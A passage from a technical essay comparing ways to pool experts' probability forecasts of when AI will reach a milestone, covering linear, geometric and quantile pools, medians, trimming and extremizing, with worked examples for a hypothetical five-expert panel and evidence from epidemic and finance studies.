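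*Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) recommends a hybrid for cases like this. The method divides the possible outcomes into regions, pools geometrically inside each region where the forecasts are compatible, and then adds the regions together as a linear pool would. In an illustration with two partly overlapping forecasts, the shared region gets 68% of the probability, and the regions that only one forecast covers get 11% and 21%. These shares depend on a starting distribution, which the user must supply and which must cover every region.

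Another compromise, which Koliander and colleagues call Hölder pooling, is to raise the experts' probabilities to some power α, average them, raise the result to the power 1/α and rescale. If α is 1, this gives the linear pool, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the logarithmic pool. With any α above 0, E's zero no longer makes the pooled probability zero. For 2060, the five experts' pool is 51% with α = 1, 48% with α = 0.5 and 15% with α = 0.1. The ministry still has to make an arbitrary choice, now of α instead of a floor.

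### Pooling one date at a time

The geometric pool can give probabilities that don't add up to 100% even when nobody gives an extreme answer. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric pool gives each event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to a little over 97%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third.

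Date forecasts have the same problem, but it is easy to miss because pooling each date separately still gives probabilities that rise over time, as in an ordinary date forecast. For A to D, the pooled probabilities imply a 34% chance that the milestone arrives between 2040 and 2060 (69.8% minus 35.4%). But if the ministry asked the experts about that period directly, they would answer 15%, 30%, 30% and 15%, and the geometric pool of those answers is 22%.

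The logarithmic pool of the full distributions avoids the contradiction, because it rescales all the outcomes together. Here the outcomes are arrival in each of the four periods up to 2100, arrival after 2100, and never:

| A to D only | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 19.0% | 41.3% | 63.8% | 81.0% | 89.3% |
| Geometric pool, date by date | 9.7% | 35.4% | 69.8% | 90.3% | 94.7% |
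| Logarithmic pool, all outcomes | 12.8% | 39.2% | 71.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Pooling date by date is also not externally Bayesian when the evidence is the passing of time. If the milestone has not arrived by 2060, updating the date-by-date pool gives an 82% chance that it ever will, while pooling the experts' updated answers gives 79%. The evidence no longer counts as shared, because the experts disagree about how much the milestone's absence by 2060 counts against "ever", which depends on how early each expected it.

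One commenter on the essay defended averaging log odds by saying that you can rescale the three answers to sum to 1. The essay's author replied that the answer then depends on which other questions you ask. The probability of the first event is 32.5% if the experts consider it alone and 33.3% if they also consider the other two. Adding those questions can never lower the probability, whatever the experts believe. A forecaster who knows in advance that more questions can only raise the probability should have raised it already.

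In the example panel, the logarithmic pool of A to D gives 35.4% for "by 2040" if the only other outcome is "not by 2040". With the four periods and a single category for everything after 2100, it gives 37.2%. Separating "after 2100" from "never" raises this to 39.2%, although no expert has changed their forecast for 2040. The experts disagree about how to divide the later outcomes, and disagreement lowers the geometric mean. Each split therefore reduces the later outcomes' combined share, and rescaling raises the share of the earlier ones.

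A ministry could settle its list of outcomes before it sees any answers, so that it can't choose the list to suit the result. But no formula will remove the trade-off. Koliander and colleagues consider rules that calculate an event's probability using only the experts' probabilities for that event. With a continuous range of possible dates, the linear pool is the only such rule. If the rule must also be externally Bayesian, it has to copy one expert and ignore the rest.

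### Who controls the far tail now

In a linear pool, the expert with the heaviest tail controls the probability of very late dates. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the arithmetic for power laws, which are quantities that shrink like 1/t raised to some exponent. In a weighted sum of power laws, the term with the smallest exponent eventually dominates.

A logarithmic pool instead averages the exponents of the experts' tails. Suppose one expert's probability that the milestone has not been reached after t years falls like 1/t, and another's falls like 1/t³. With equal weights, the linear pool falls like 1/t and has an infinite average date, while the logarithmic pool falls like 1/t² and has a finite one. As *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) notes, the tail of a product of distributions depends only on the tails being multiplied, so the experts'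 forecasts for the next few decades don't affect whether the logarithmic pool's average date is finite.

If one forecast's tail is thinner than any power law, the logarithmic pool's tail is too. In the first section's invented example, one forecast is heavy-tailed and the other's remaining probability halves every ten years. After 200 years, the heavy-tailed forecast still has 4.8% left, the linear pool has 2.4%, and the logarithmic pool has about 0.01%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool's remaining probability halves at least every 20 years, however heavy the other forecast's tail is.

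How soon this happens depends on the weights. If 99 experts give the heavy-tailed forecast and one gives the thin-tailed forecast, the thin tail contributes a factor that halves only every thousand years. This makes the average date finite but barely changes the forecast for the coming century.

An expert who gives no probability to arrival after a fixed date has a much faster effect. In the example panel, A gives 99% by 2100 and 99% for "ever", which leaves 0% for arrival after 2100. B, C and D give that outcome 3%, 10% and 20%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0%, so the last two figures in its row above are both 92.5%. A may not have meant to rule out arrival after 2100. If A's figure for "ever" had been 99.1%, the pool would have put about 4% after 2100. Dividing the future into finer periods makes hidden zeros like this more likely, because a forecast in whole percentages has to give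 0% to many of the periods.

### Is an extreme answer evidence?

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, argue that a calibrated expert who gives a very low probability deserves the influence it has on the pool. An answer of 0.1% from that expert reflects strong evidence, while an answer of 50% may reflect none, so it makes sense for the pool to end up closer to the confident expert.

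The paper also studies a forecaster who learns from experience how much weight to give each expert in a logarithmic pool. If the experts can be wrong in any way, no method of learning the weights is safe, because one sufficiently confident mistake can cause a larger loss than good forecasts on every later question can recover. If the experts are calibrated, in the long run the paper's method does almost as well per question as the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight. This holds even if the experts are only roughly calibrated, provided none of them understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. E meets that condition only if the milestone really is impossible.

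Checking whether an expert's tiny probabilities are calibrated takes a very long record, which nobody has for new technologies. Even if an expert had given a probability of 0.1% to each of 3,000 independent events and none had happened, we could be only 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

Sometimes an expert answers zero because they have observed something that rules the outcome out, and then the veto is right. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same prior about two tosses of a coin. One sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Each gives 0% to the sequences they have ruled out. The logarithmic pool of their opinions correctly puts 100% on heads followed by tails, while the linear pool gives that sequence only a third. But Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that the two people could more easily tell each other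 what they saw. The ministry can likewise ask E for the reason behind the answer. If E has a proof that the milestone is impossible, others can check it, but a strong impression doesn't rule out the milestone the way seeing a toss rules out a sequence.

The geometric pool can also underweight evidence. Suppose two people share a prior about a coin's bias, one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that pooling their opinions gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 100 heads in 200. With 50 such people, the pool uses one fiftieth of the evidence. They conclude that the method "must be handled with care".

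When several experts have moderate evidence pointing the same way, the pool still can't be more confident than the most confident of them, yet one expert with an extreme forecast can outweigh all the others. If one expert says one in a thousand, it takes five experts at 80% to bring the pool back to 50%, and if that expert says one in a million, it takes ten.

However, random errors in the experts' log odds can cancel out in the geometric pool. Another commenter on the essay imagined experts whose log odds equal the correct value plus random noise. Suppose the correct probability is 1%, and two experts misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions and answer 9.2% and 0.1%. The geometric pool is exactly 1%, while the linear pool is 4.6%. The essay's author objected that even a single noisy answer should be corrected for the expected noise rather than taken at face value. The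 commenter accepted this but noted that with many forecasters the average of the log odds would still approach the correct value, while the average of the probabilities would not.

The errors cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions, and errors from overconfidence aren't. If every expert doubles their log odds, they all give 1.2% to an event that deserves 10%, and so does the pool. If only some experts are overconfident, they get more influence than their better calibrated colleagues, because influence in a geometric pool grows with the size of the log odds. Rounding to 0% is worse, since no finite error in the other direction can offset it.

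Small probabilities given in a survey may not reflect stable beliefs either. In the extinction survey described in the first section, a change of wording moved the median answer. If a change of wording moved one expert in a panel of five as far, the pooled odds would change by a factor of about 15.

This suggests a less arbitrary way to choose a floor for E. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that E's reasoning is mistaken, and that if it is, the other four experts' pooled 69.8% for 2060 is the best estimate. Then E's answer cannot justify a probability below 1% of 69.8%, or about 0.7%. With that floor, the pool is 42%. If the ministry puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, the floor is 0.07% and the pool is 31%. The ministry can discuss and defend a floor based on E's reliability, but the choice between these two estimates of reliability still moves the forecast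 by 11 points.

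## Does it help to average dates, take the median or drop the extremes?

If the ministry doesn't want to choose a floor for E's 0%, it can average the experts' dates instead of their probabilities. B gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2040 and D gives it a 50% chance by 2100, so their average date for 50% is 2070. Doing the same for every other probability produces a whole curve. This is quantile averaging. If Q₁(u) is the date by which the first expert gives the milestone a probability of u, and w₁ is that expert's weight, the pooled date is

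Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

On a graph with dates along the bottom, the linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging does so horizontally. For B and D, the linear pool reaches 50% in 2060, ten years earlier than the average of their dates. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace quantile averaging to a 1912 work by the biologist Vincent.

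When every expert's average date is finite, both methods give the same average date. An expert's average date is the average of Q(u) over u from 0 to 1, so averaging the experts' Q(u) also averages their average dates. The linear pool averages them too. But the quantile average has the lower variance, as Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* For the two bell curves pooled earlier, centred on 100 and 120, the linear pool's standard deviation was about 12.7. The quantile average of the same curves is a single bell curve centred on 110, with a standard deviation of 7.5.

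### Noise or real disagreement

Quantile averaging therefore removes most of the disagreement between experts from the result. Whether this is desirable depends on why they disagree. Howerton and colleagues distinguish two cases in their guide to combining epidemic projections. Quantile averaging suits forecasts that are noisy versions of one correct forecast, because high and low errors should cancel. If the forecasts instead describe different ways the world could turn out, the result should keep the disagreement, and the linear pool is more suitable.

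Simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 illustrate this. The four models differ in how fast the disease spreads. In one version, immunity also wanes in two of the models and lasts in the other two. Waning immunity greatly increases the total number of cases in a year because people can catch the disease again. The linear pool had one peak at 500 to 1,000 cases and another at 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging moved the second peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, although neither assumption about immunity generally leads to totals in that range. The linear pool scored better than quantile averaging against 84% of the simulated outcomes.

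The number of cases in the worst week hardly depends on whether immunity wanes, so the models' forecasts of it differed mainly because they assumed different rates of spread. Quantile averaging scored better for 54% of these outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the four models' rates.

In the example panel, A and B might differ only because they weigh the same evidence slightly differently, so their disagreement could be close to noise. A and E disagree about whether the milestone will happen at all, and no compromise date between 2030 and "never" represents either view. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts sometimes fall into groups with similar assumptions, and that differences within a group may call for a different pooling rule than differences between groups.

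### Averaging dates when some are infinite

D thinks there is a 70% chance that the milestone will ever be reached, so D has no date for any probability above 70%. If "never" counts as a date at infinity, averaging it with any other expert's date also gives infinity. The quantile average of A to D therefore levels off at 70%, leaving a 30% chance that the milestone is never reached. The linear pool of the same four experts puts that chance at about 11%.

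In general, the pooled never-probability is the largest one given by any expert with a nonzero weight, however small. If 99 experts gave A's forecast, with its 1% never-probability, and one gave D's, with its 30%, the pooled median would stay within a year of 2030, but the pooled never-probability would still be 30%. Adding E, whose never-probability is 100%, makes every pooled date infinite, so E has the same veto as in the geometric pool.

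Statisticians who study quantile averaging usually exclude such forecasts from the start. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, point out that the method cannot handle a curve with a flat stretch, because one probability then corresponds to many dates. They assume that every forecast's curve keeps rising.

Heavy tails cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose one expert, with weight w, thinks the probability that the milestone is still to come after t years is (k/t)^a for large t, where k is a constant and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. Suppose also that the other experts' tails are thinner. For large enough t, their probabilities that the milestone is still to come are negligible beside this expert's, so the linear pool's probability is about w times this expert's, or w × (k/t)^a.

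For quantile averaging, start with a small remaining probability s and find the date. The expert's forecast falls to s after k × s^(−1/a) years. The other forecasts fall to s so much sooner that their dates hardly affect the average, and the pooled date is about

t = w × k × s^(−1/a)

Solving for s gives

s = (wk/t)^a = w^a × (k/t)^a

Quantile averaging therefore keeps a share w^a of the tail, while the linear pool keeps w whatever the exponent.

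| Exponent a | Expert's average date | Share kept by quantile averaging if w = 20% | Share kept if w = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | finite | 4% | 0.01% |
| 1 | infinite | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | infinite | 45% | 10% |
| 0.1 | infinite | 85% | 63% |
| tending to 0 | infinite | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |

When a is above 1, quantile averaging keeps less of the tail than the linear pool does, which fits its smaller spread. Fakoor and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of thinner tails that includes bell curves. The order reverses once a falls below 1, and a = 1 is also where the expert's average date becomes infinite. "Never" is the limiting case a = 0, where the tail no longer shrinks with time.

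Averaging dates also delays the early part of the curve, which matters more to a ministry that fears being unprepared. A gives the milestone a 20% chance by some date before 2030, B by 2030, C by 2036 and D by 2060. These dates average 2038 or 2039, depending on A's exact date, whereas the linear pool of the same four experts reaches 20% in 2030. A sceptic whose date is a century later than everyone else's can make the average much later, and no optimist can offset that because the milestone cannot arrive in the past. Howerton and colleagues warn that using quantile averaging in the wrong place can leave decision makers unprepared for extreme events, while using the linear pool in the wrong place may suggest more drastic action than necessary.

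### Three possible repairs

The ministry could replace "never" with a very late year. With 2200 as E's median, the five medians average 2085, and with 3000 they average 2245. Each extra century adds 20 years to the average. The choice of year is as arbitrary as the choice of floor in a geometric pool, and it affects the result at least as much.

A better repair uses the two-part forecast. The ministry can average the experts' probabilities that the milestone is ever reached and, separately, the dates they expect if it is. The first average is 71.4%, as in the linear pool. For the second, E has no dates, and the other four experts' conditional medians of about 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2080 average 2050. The pooled forecast is therefore a 71.4% chance that the milestone is ever reached and, if it is, an even chance that this happens by 2050. Multiplying the two parts gives an overall median of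 about 2063, four years later than the linear pool's. This method treats the experts' disagreement about whether the milestone will be reached as real, but their disagreement about when as noise. The second assumption is debatable, since D may expect the milestone late for a reason that the others have missed.

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two directions of averaging that also works when an expert answers "never". They average the points where the experts' curves cross a slanted line, then move the line to trace the pooled curve. A slanted line crosses even a flat curve at one point, so the method can handle E's forecast. In the example panel, any slant brings the pooled probability of "ever" back to 71.4%, but the closer the line is to horizontal, the later the pooled dates become. Taylor and Meng recommend choosing the angle from past forecasts and outcomes, which the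 ministry doesn't have.

### The middle expert

The median pool needs no adjustment. For each date it takes the middle of the five probabilities, which gives 5% by 2030, 30% by 2040, 60% by 2060, 80% by 2100 and 90% for "ever". The curve reaches 50% in about 2053. In this panel, expert C is in the middle at every date, so the pool is the same as C's forecast. If the experts' curves crossed, different experts would supply different parts of the pooled curve.

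Taking the median of the dates gives the same answer. The five experts' median dates are 2030, 2040, 2053, 2100 and "never", and the middle one is 2053. The two methods agree because the median probability for any year is at least 50% if at least three of the five experts give that year 50% or more. Those three experts' median dates are then that year or earlier, so the median of all five dates is too. This also works when some experts answer "never", because it only depends on how many experts reach 50% by a given year.

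With an even number of experts, the median is usually the average of the middle two answers, and the result again depends on whether you pool probabilities or dates. Without E, the middle probabilities for 2060 are 60% and 80%, so the pooled forecast reaches 70% in 2060. But the middle dates for reaching 70% are about 2053 and 2080, which average about 2067.

The median's strength is that one expert's exaggeration does not change it. E could answer one in a million or 4% for 2030, and the median pool would stay at 5%. If A answered 100% for 2030 instead of 50%, the median pool would still be 5%, while the linear pool would rise from 15.2% to 25.2%. But if A has seen something that the others have not, that information is lost from the median pool.

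The median can also change abruptly. If D switched to "never", the median would stay the same, because D was already below the middle. If C then switched too, three of the five experts would be saying "never", and the median would fall to 0% at every date. Its probability of "ever" would drop from 90% to 0%, while the linear pool's would fall from 71.4% to 57.4% after D's switch and to 39.4% after C's. The same can happen in larger panels. If 50 out of 101 experts say "never", the median is the lowest answer among the other 51, and one more "never" makes it zero. This matters for surveys of AI experts, which usually report medians.

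Like the geometric pool, the median pool can give inconsistent probabilities when the ministry asks about periods. The pooled curve implies a 30% chance of arrival between 2040 and 2060, but the median of the experts' own probabilities for that period is 15%. The medians for all four periods up to 2100, for arrival after 2100 and for "never" add up to 73% instead of 100%.

Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, showed that the median is better calibrated than the average of the probabilities (the linear pool) when the experts are independent and well calibrated. According to Taylor and Meng, the median of calibrated forecasts is still too spread out, though less so than the linear pool. For single-number forecasts, Francis Galton argued for the median after collecting 787 guesses of an ox's weight in 1906, when the middle guess was within nine pounds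 of the truth. Wang and colleagues find little consensus since then on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

### Dropping the outer answers, or the inner ones

Trimming lies between the linear pool and the median pool. In the example panel, the ministry drops the highest and lowest answers for each date and averages the remaining three. Dropping two from each end would leave only the middle answer, which is the median pool. The opposite approach is to drop the middle answer and average the outer four:

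| Pool of A to E | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15.2% | 33.0% | 51.0% | 64.8% | 71.4% | about 2059 |
| Highest and lowest dropped | 8.7% | 28.3% | 53.3% | 75.0% | 86.0% | about 2057 |
| Median pool | 5.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | about 2053 |
| Middle answer dropped | 17.8% | 33.8% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 66.8% | about 2064 |

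Trimming the outer answers makes the pooled curve steeper, with less probability on both early arrival and "never". *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes this method to reduce the linear pool's excess spread. Dropping the middle answers widens the forecast, which Howerton and colleagues recommend when the experts are overconfident and their answers are close together. The five experts in the example panel disagree so much that dropping the middle answers would be hard to justify, even if all of them are overconfident.

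Taking the median instead of the average can make the pooled forecast overconfident. Grushka-Cockayne, Jose and Lichtendahl (2017), in *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, model forecasters who are overconfident and also fit their forecasts too closely to past data. In their model, intervals from the average forecast contain the outcome too often, while intervals from the median contain it too rarely. The paper recommends a trimmed average because it is better calibrated.

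Trimming limits the effect of how extreme an expert's answer is, but the pool still depends on whether that answer is high or low. Suppose E changes from "never" to certainty that the milestone will arrive by 2040. The ministry drops E's answer both times because it is at the edge of the panel, but the other answer it drops changes from A's 80% to D's 5%. The trimmed pool therefore rises 25 points, from 28.3% to 53.3%, while the linear pool rises 20.

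The trimmed result also depends on the number of sceptics. If D joined E in saying "never", the ministry would drop one of the two zeros and give the other a weight of one third. The trimmed pool's probability of "ever" would then fall from 86% to 63%. Panel size matters too, because leaving out one forecast discards 20% of the information in a panel of five but only 2% in a panel of 50, as Howerton and colleagues point out.

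Some analysts rank the forecasts by their average dates and drop whole forecasts from each end. This fails in the example panel because all five experts have an infinite average date, so they tie. The ministry would have to trim date by date, as above, or rank the experts by their medians.

### Tests on epidemics

The most relevant large test of trimming comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked four to nine research teams at a time to project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, usually several months ahead. Each round covered four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less transmissible variant. From the fourth round onwards, the hub's main forecast was a linear pool that left out the highest and lowest values, so only two values remained when four teams took part.

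Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, evaluated the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. A projection can fail because the model is bad or because its scenario never happened, and they wanted to measure only the first kind of failure. They therefore kept the scenarios closest to what happened and excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant, which left 31% of the scenario-week combinations. They scored the projections with a rule that penalises an interval for being wide and for missing the outcome.

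The trimmed pool scored better than both the untrimmed linear pool and the median. It came first in 19 of 42 comparisons (one for each of the three outcomes in each round), more often than any single model. Its 95% intervals contained the observed number of cases 79% of the time, compared with a median of 40% for the individual models. The results for hospital admissions and deaths were almost the same.

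A 95% interval that contains the outcome 79% of the time is still too narrow, and trimming narrows a pool further. Trimming presumably helped here because the values it dropped were often so far out that the penalty for including them, a wider interval, would have outweighed the benefit of missing fewer outcomes. The hub's result therefore does not show that the linear pool was too spread out in the way the theory of calibrated experts predicts.

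The ranking of these methods is less clear over shorter periods. Taylor and Meng compared forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths, one to four weeks ahead, for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Averaged over these 52 series, the trimmed linear pool was 2.8% more accurate than the plain linear pool, the median was 1.9% more accurate and quantile averaging was 5.0% less accurate. For the national series alone, quantile averaging was 5.5% more accurate than the plain linear pool and about as accurate as the trimmed pool. Taylor and Meng gave the trimmed pool one advantage over the median by using earlier weeks to choose how many forecasts to drop.

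In *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) conclude from the wider literature that no single way of combining forecasts is best in every setting. For short-term COVID-19 forecasts, they report that the median performed about as well as a weighted average and was more robust when individual models' accuracy changed. They attribute the trimmed pool's success in longer-term projections to the models being more overconfident.

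### Tests on finance and expert judgement

In finance, the direction of the forecasters' errors mattered. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) tested 19 ways of combining forecasts from 90 methods on six stock indices. Each method forecast the loss that an index should exceed on only 2.5% of days, and the average loss on those days. Averaging the probabilities was 14.4% more accurate than a simple benchmark. The improvement was 14.3% for dropping only the least extreme forecasts, 14.2% for the median, 14.1% for averaging the forecast losses and 14.0% for dropping equal numbers from both ends.

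These gaps are small, but they all arose because the 90 methods together underestimated the risk. Rules that produced more extreme forecasts corrected this, while trimming both ends equally did not. Weighting a smaller set of methods by their past accuracy gave the best results. It scored up to 14.9% when Taylor and Wang fitted the methods and weights to the previous 1,800 trading days, and up to 17.4% when they used only the previous 900.

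Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging also beat the linear pool on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, even when the linear pool was already overconfident. But panels that assess a set of uncertain quantities for a particular study are closer to the ministry's case than regular economic surveys. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested the statistical accuracy of pooled forecasts from 49 such studies. At the 5% level, the test rejected quantile averaging in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in two. A perfectly accurate method would fail in two or three of the 49 by chance.

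Some evidence on trimming also comes from human forecasters. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, pooled ranges that volunteers had given for quantities they were unsure of, and several pooling methods reduced overconfidence. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, report that trimming equally from both ends did better in Park and Budescu's study than the simple average, the median or one-sided trimming. Taylor and Taylor also describe a later test, using statistical models' forecasts for 100,000 data series, in which the median and the trimming of inner values did best.

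### What carries over to a single event

All of these tests concern quantities with finite values, so no forecaster could answer "never". Quantile averaging did badly in many of them even without the infinite dates that can arise in AI forecasts. The tests of the median and of trimming don't show whether the sceptics dropped from a panel tend to be right.

Several of the better results also depended on repeated forecasts and outcomes. Taylor and Meng could adjust the amount of trimming as new deaths data arrived, and Taylor and Wang could see from thousands of trading days that their methods underestimated losses. The ministry has no such record to show whether its experts are too sceptical or too optimistic. It can trim both ends equally, but only by guessing that the errors on the two sides are about equally large. In the example panel, equal trimming lowers the probability of arrival by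 2030 from 15.2% to 8.7%.

The ministry can distinguish noise from real disagreement without a track record by asking the experts for their reasons. If A and D agree on how AI develops and differ only on how fast, there is a case for averaging their dates. If E believes the milestone is impossible and A believes it is nearly here, dropping both answers leaves out the two possibilities whose consequences differ most.

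The hub's evaluation also excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant took over, which was reasonable for judging models whose scenarios had not included that variant. Such variants appeared 22 weeks into a projection on average. A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone covers decades and has to allow for surprises such as a ban or an unexpected technical advance.

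## When should a pooled forecast be pushed towards 0 or 1?

If all five experts gave the milestone a 60% chance by 2060, every rule so far, applied to that question alone, would also give 60%. That may be too cautious. Baron and colleagues argued in 2014 that if forecasters who all say 60% are using different information, someone who knew all of it "would have a right to much higher confidence", a remark that Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) quote in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. Extremizing tries to recover that confidence. It replaces a pooled probability p with

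p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

where d is a factor above 1. This is the same as multiplying the log odds by d. A factor of 2.5 turns 60% into 73% and 40% into 27%, and leaves 50% where it is.

### Missing evidence and noise

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why an average tends to be too close to 0.5. The first is that each expert has only part of the evidence, so a careful expert stays fairly close to the probability they started from. The average is just as cautious, although the group has more evidence than any member. Lichtendahl and colleagues describe the same problem as double counting, because every forecast gives some weight to the common starting point, which should be counted only once in the pool.

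The two experts from the discussion of linear pooling start at 50% and each reach 25% on independent evidence. Each piece of evidence moves the log odds by −1.10, so the two together lead to −2.20, or 10%. Averaging the experts' log odds gives only −1.10, or 25%, so the average should be multiplied by 2. With n experts whose evidence is independent, the right factor is n.

The second reason is noise. A probability cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so when the correct answer is near one end, errors can be larger towards the middle than towards that end. In the earlier example, two experts misjudge the odds of a 1% event tenfold in opposite directions. A factor of about 1.5 would bring their linear pool back from 4.6% to 1%. But the right factor can depend on the pooling rule. Their geometric pool is already at 1%, and the same factor would push it down to 0.1%.

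### Away from what?

Noise of this kind pulls answers towards 50%, whereas missing evidence leaves them too close to the experts' starting probability, which may not be 50%. If the two experts had started at 10%, their answers of 25% would have been a move up, and the right pooled forecast would be 50%. The formula above, with a factor of 2, would still give 10%, lowering the forecast when it should be raised.

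Extremizing for missing evidence therefore needs a baseline. If b is the log odds of the baseline and m the log odds of the pooled forecast, the extremized log odds are

b + d × (m − b)

With a baseline of 50%, b is 0 and this is the original formula. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is more extreme there than one of 30%, because it is further from the 10% baseline. The original formula lowers a 30% forecast because it is below 50%, even though it is above the baseline. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise extremize averages of numerical estimates away from the marginal mean, which is the expected value before anyone has seen the experts' evidence.

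Experts forecasting human-level AI have no historical record to give them a baseline probability, as weather records do for rain, and they may have started from different baselines.

### How far to push

One way to choose the factor is to fit it to past forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, did this with more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of geopolitical events. They multiplied the average log odds by a single factor, which amounts to a baseline of 50%, and the best-fitting values lay between 1.161 and 3.921. A pooled forecast of 30% becomes 27% with the lowest factor and 3.5% with the highest. Using a factor fitted this way elsewhere assumes that the new experts are as underconfident as the old ones.

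Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that needs no past outcomes. In their set-up, the person pooling the forecasts knows the experts' estimates and the prior, but not how far the experts' evidence overlaps. The rule is to take the average and move it further from the prior:

average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

Neyman and Roughgarden then judge the rule under the pattern of overlap in the experts' evidence that makes it do worst. They measure how much the rule reduces the squared error of the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the evidence would achieve. With five experts, plain averaging guarantees about 34%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.53 guarantees 41%. The recommended factor is 1.29 for two experts and rises with the number of experts towards the square root of 3, about 1.73. It stays that low because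 it has to work reasonably well both when all the experts have seen the same evidence, where the right factor is 1, and when their evidence is independent, where the right factor can be as large as the number of experts.

The guarantee depends on the experts' evidence being substitutable, which roughly means that each new piece adds less the more you already know. This condition fails if, for example, two experts each see the result of a different coin toss and the event happens if the results differ. Together they know the answer, but each says 50%, and no factor can recover the answer from those two forecasts.

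The prior matters just as much, because Neyman and Roughgarden show that no rule can do much better than the plain average without it. They also assume that every expert reasons correctly from the same prior, so an expert who says 0% must have conclusive evidence. The theorem covers the straight-line formula above, which can produce impossible probabilities, such as a −3% chance of arrival by 2030 for the example panel with a prior of 50% and a factor of 1.53. People who extremize probabilities usually apply the factor to log odds instead, which the proof does not cover.

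A factor of 1.73 has nevertheless become a convention. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, adopted it to avoid fitting a factor too closely to the test questions. In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), using 1.73 made another AI forecaster slightly less accurate. The AI forecasters in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) were too confident of "yes" and needed pulling back. The right factor seems to depend on the group of forecasters and the kind of question, so a factor should not be applied to very different forecasters or questions.

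### Both tails shrink together

The ministry can apply the original formula to each date of its linear pool. The table uses the two ends of the range that Satopää and colleagues fitted, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five experts, and 2.5, which Lichtendahl and colleagues use to illustrate the formula.

| Factor | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever | Never-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
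| None | 15.2% | 33.0% | 51.0% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| 1.161 | 12.0% | 30.5% | 51.2% | 67.0% | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| 1.53 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 51.5% | 71.8% | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| 2.5 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 52.5% | 82.1% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| 3.921 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 53.9% | 91.6% | 97.3% | 2.7% |

Extremizing leaves the median at about 2059, because the formula doesn't change a probability of 50%, but it makes the forecast more confident that arrival will come in the middle or later part of this century. With a factor of 2.5, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls from about one in seven to one in 75, and the probability of "never" falls by two thirds. Planners may most need to see these two cases, since arrival by 2030 would leave no time to prepare and "never" would make preparation unnecessary.

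Extremizing by 2.5 is hard to reconcile with any view on which A or E might be right. It leaves the chance of arrival by 2030 below the 10 percentage points that A alone contributed to the linear pool, and the probability of "never" at 9.2%, below the 20 points that E contributed. A ministry that gives E a one-in-five chance of being right cannot also accept that 9.2%.

The extremized curve also gives an 81% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2100, although none of the five experts gives that period more than 75%. If the ministry had asked about the period directly, the linear pool would have been 49.6%, and extremizing would have lowered it to 49.0%. The two answers differ by 32 points because the extremizing factor, like the geometric pool, acts on each yes-or-no question separately.

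Extremizing can also magnify existing contradictions. Yuan and colleagues measured how far their AI forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite were from adding up to 100%. Applying the factor of 1.73 increased this measure by 61%.

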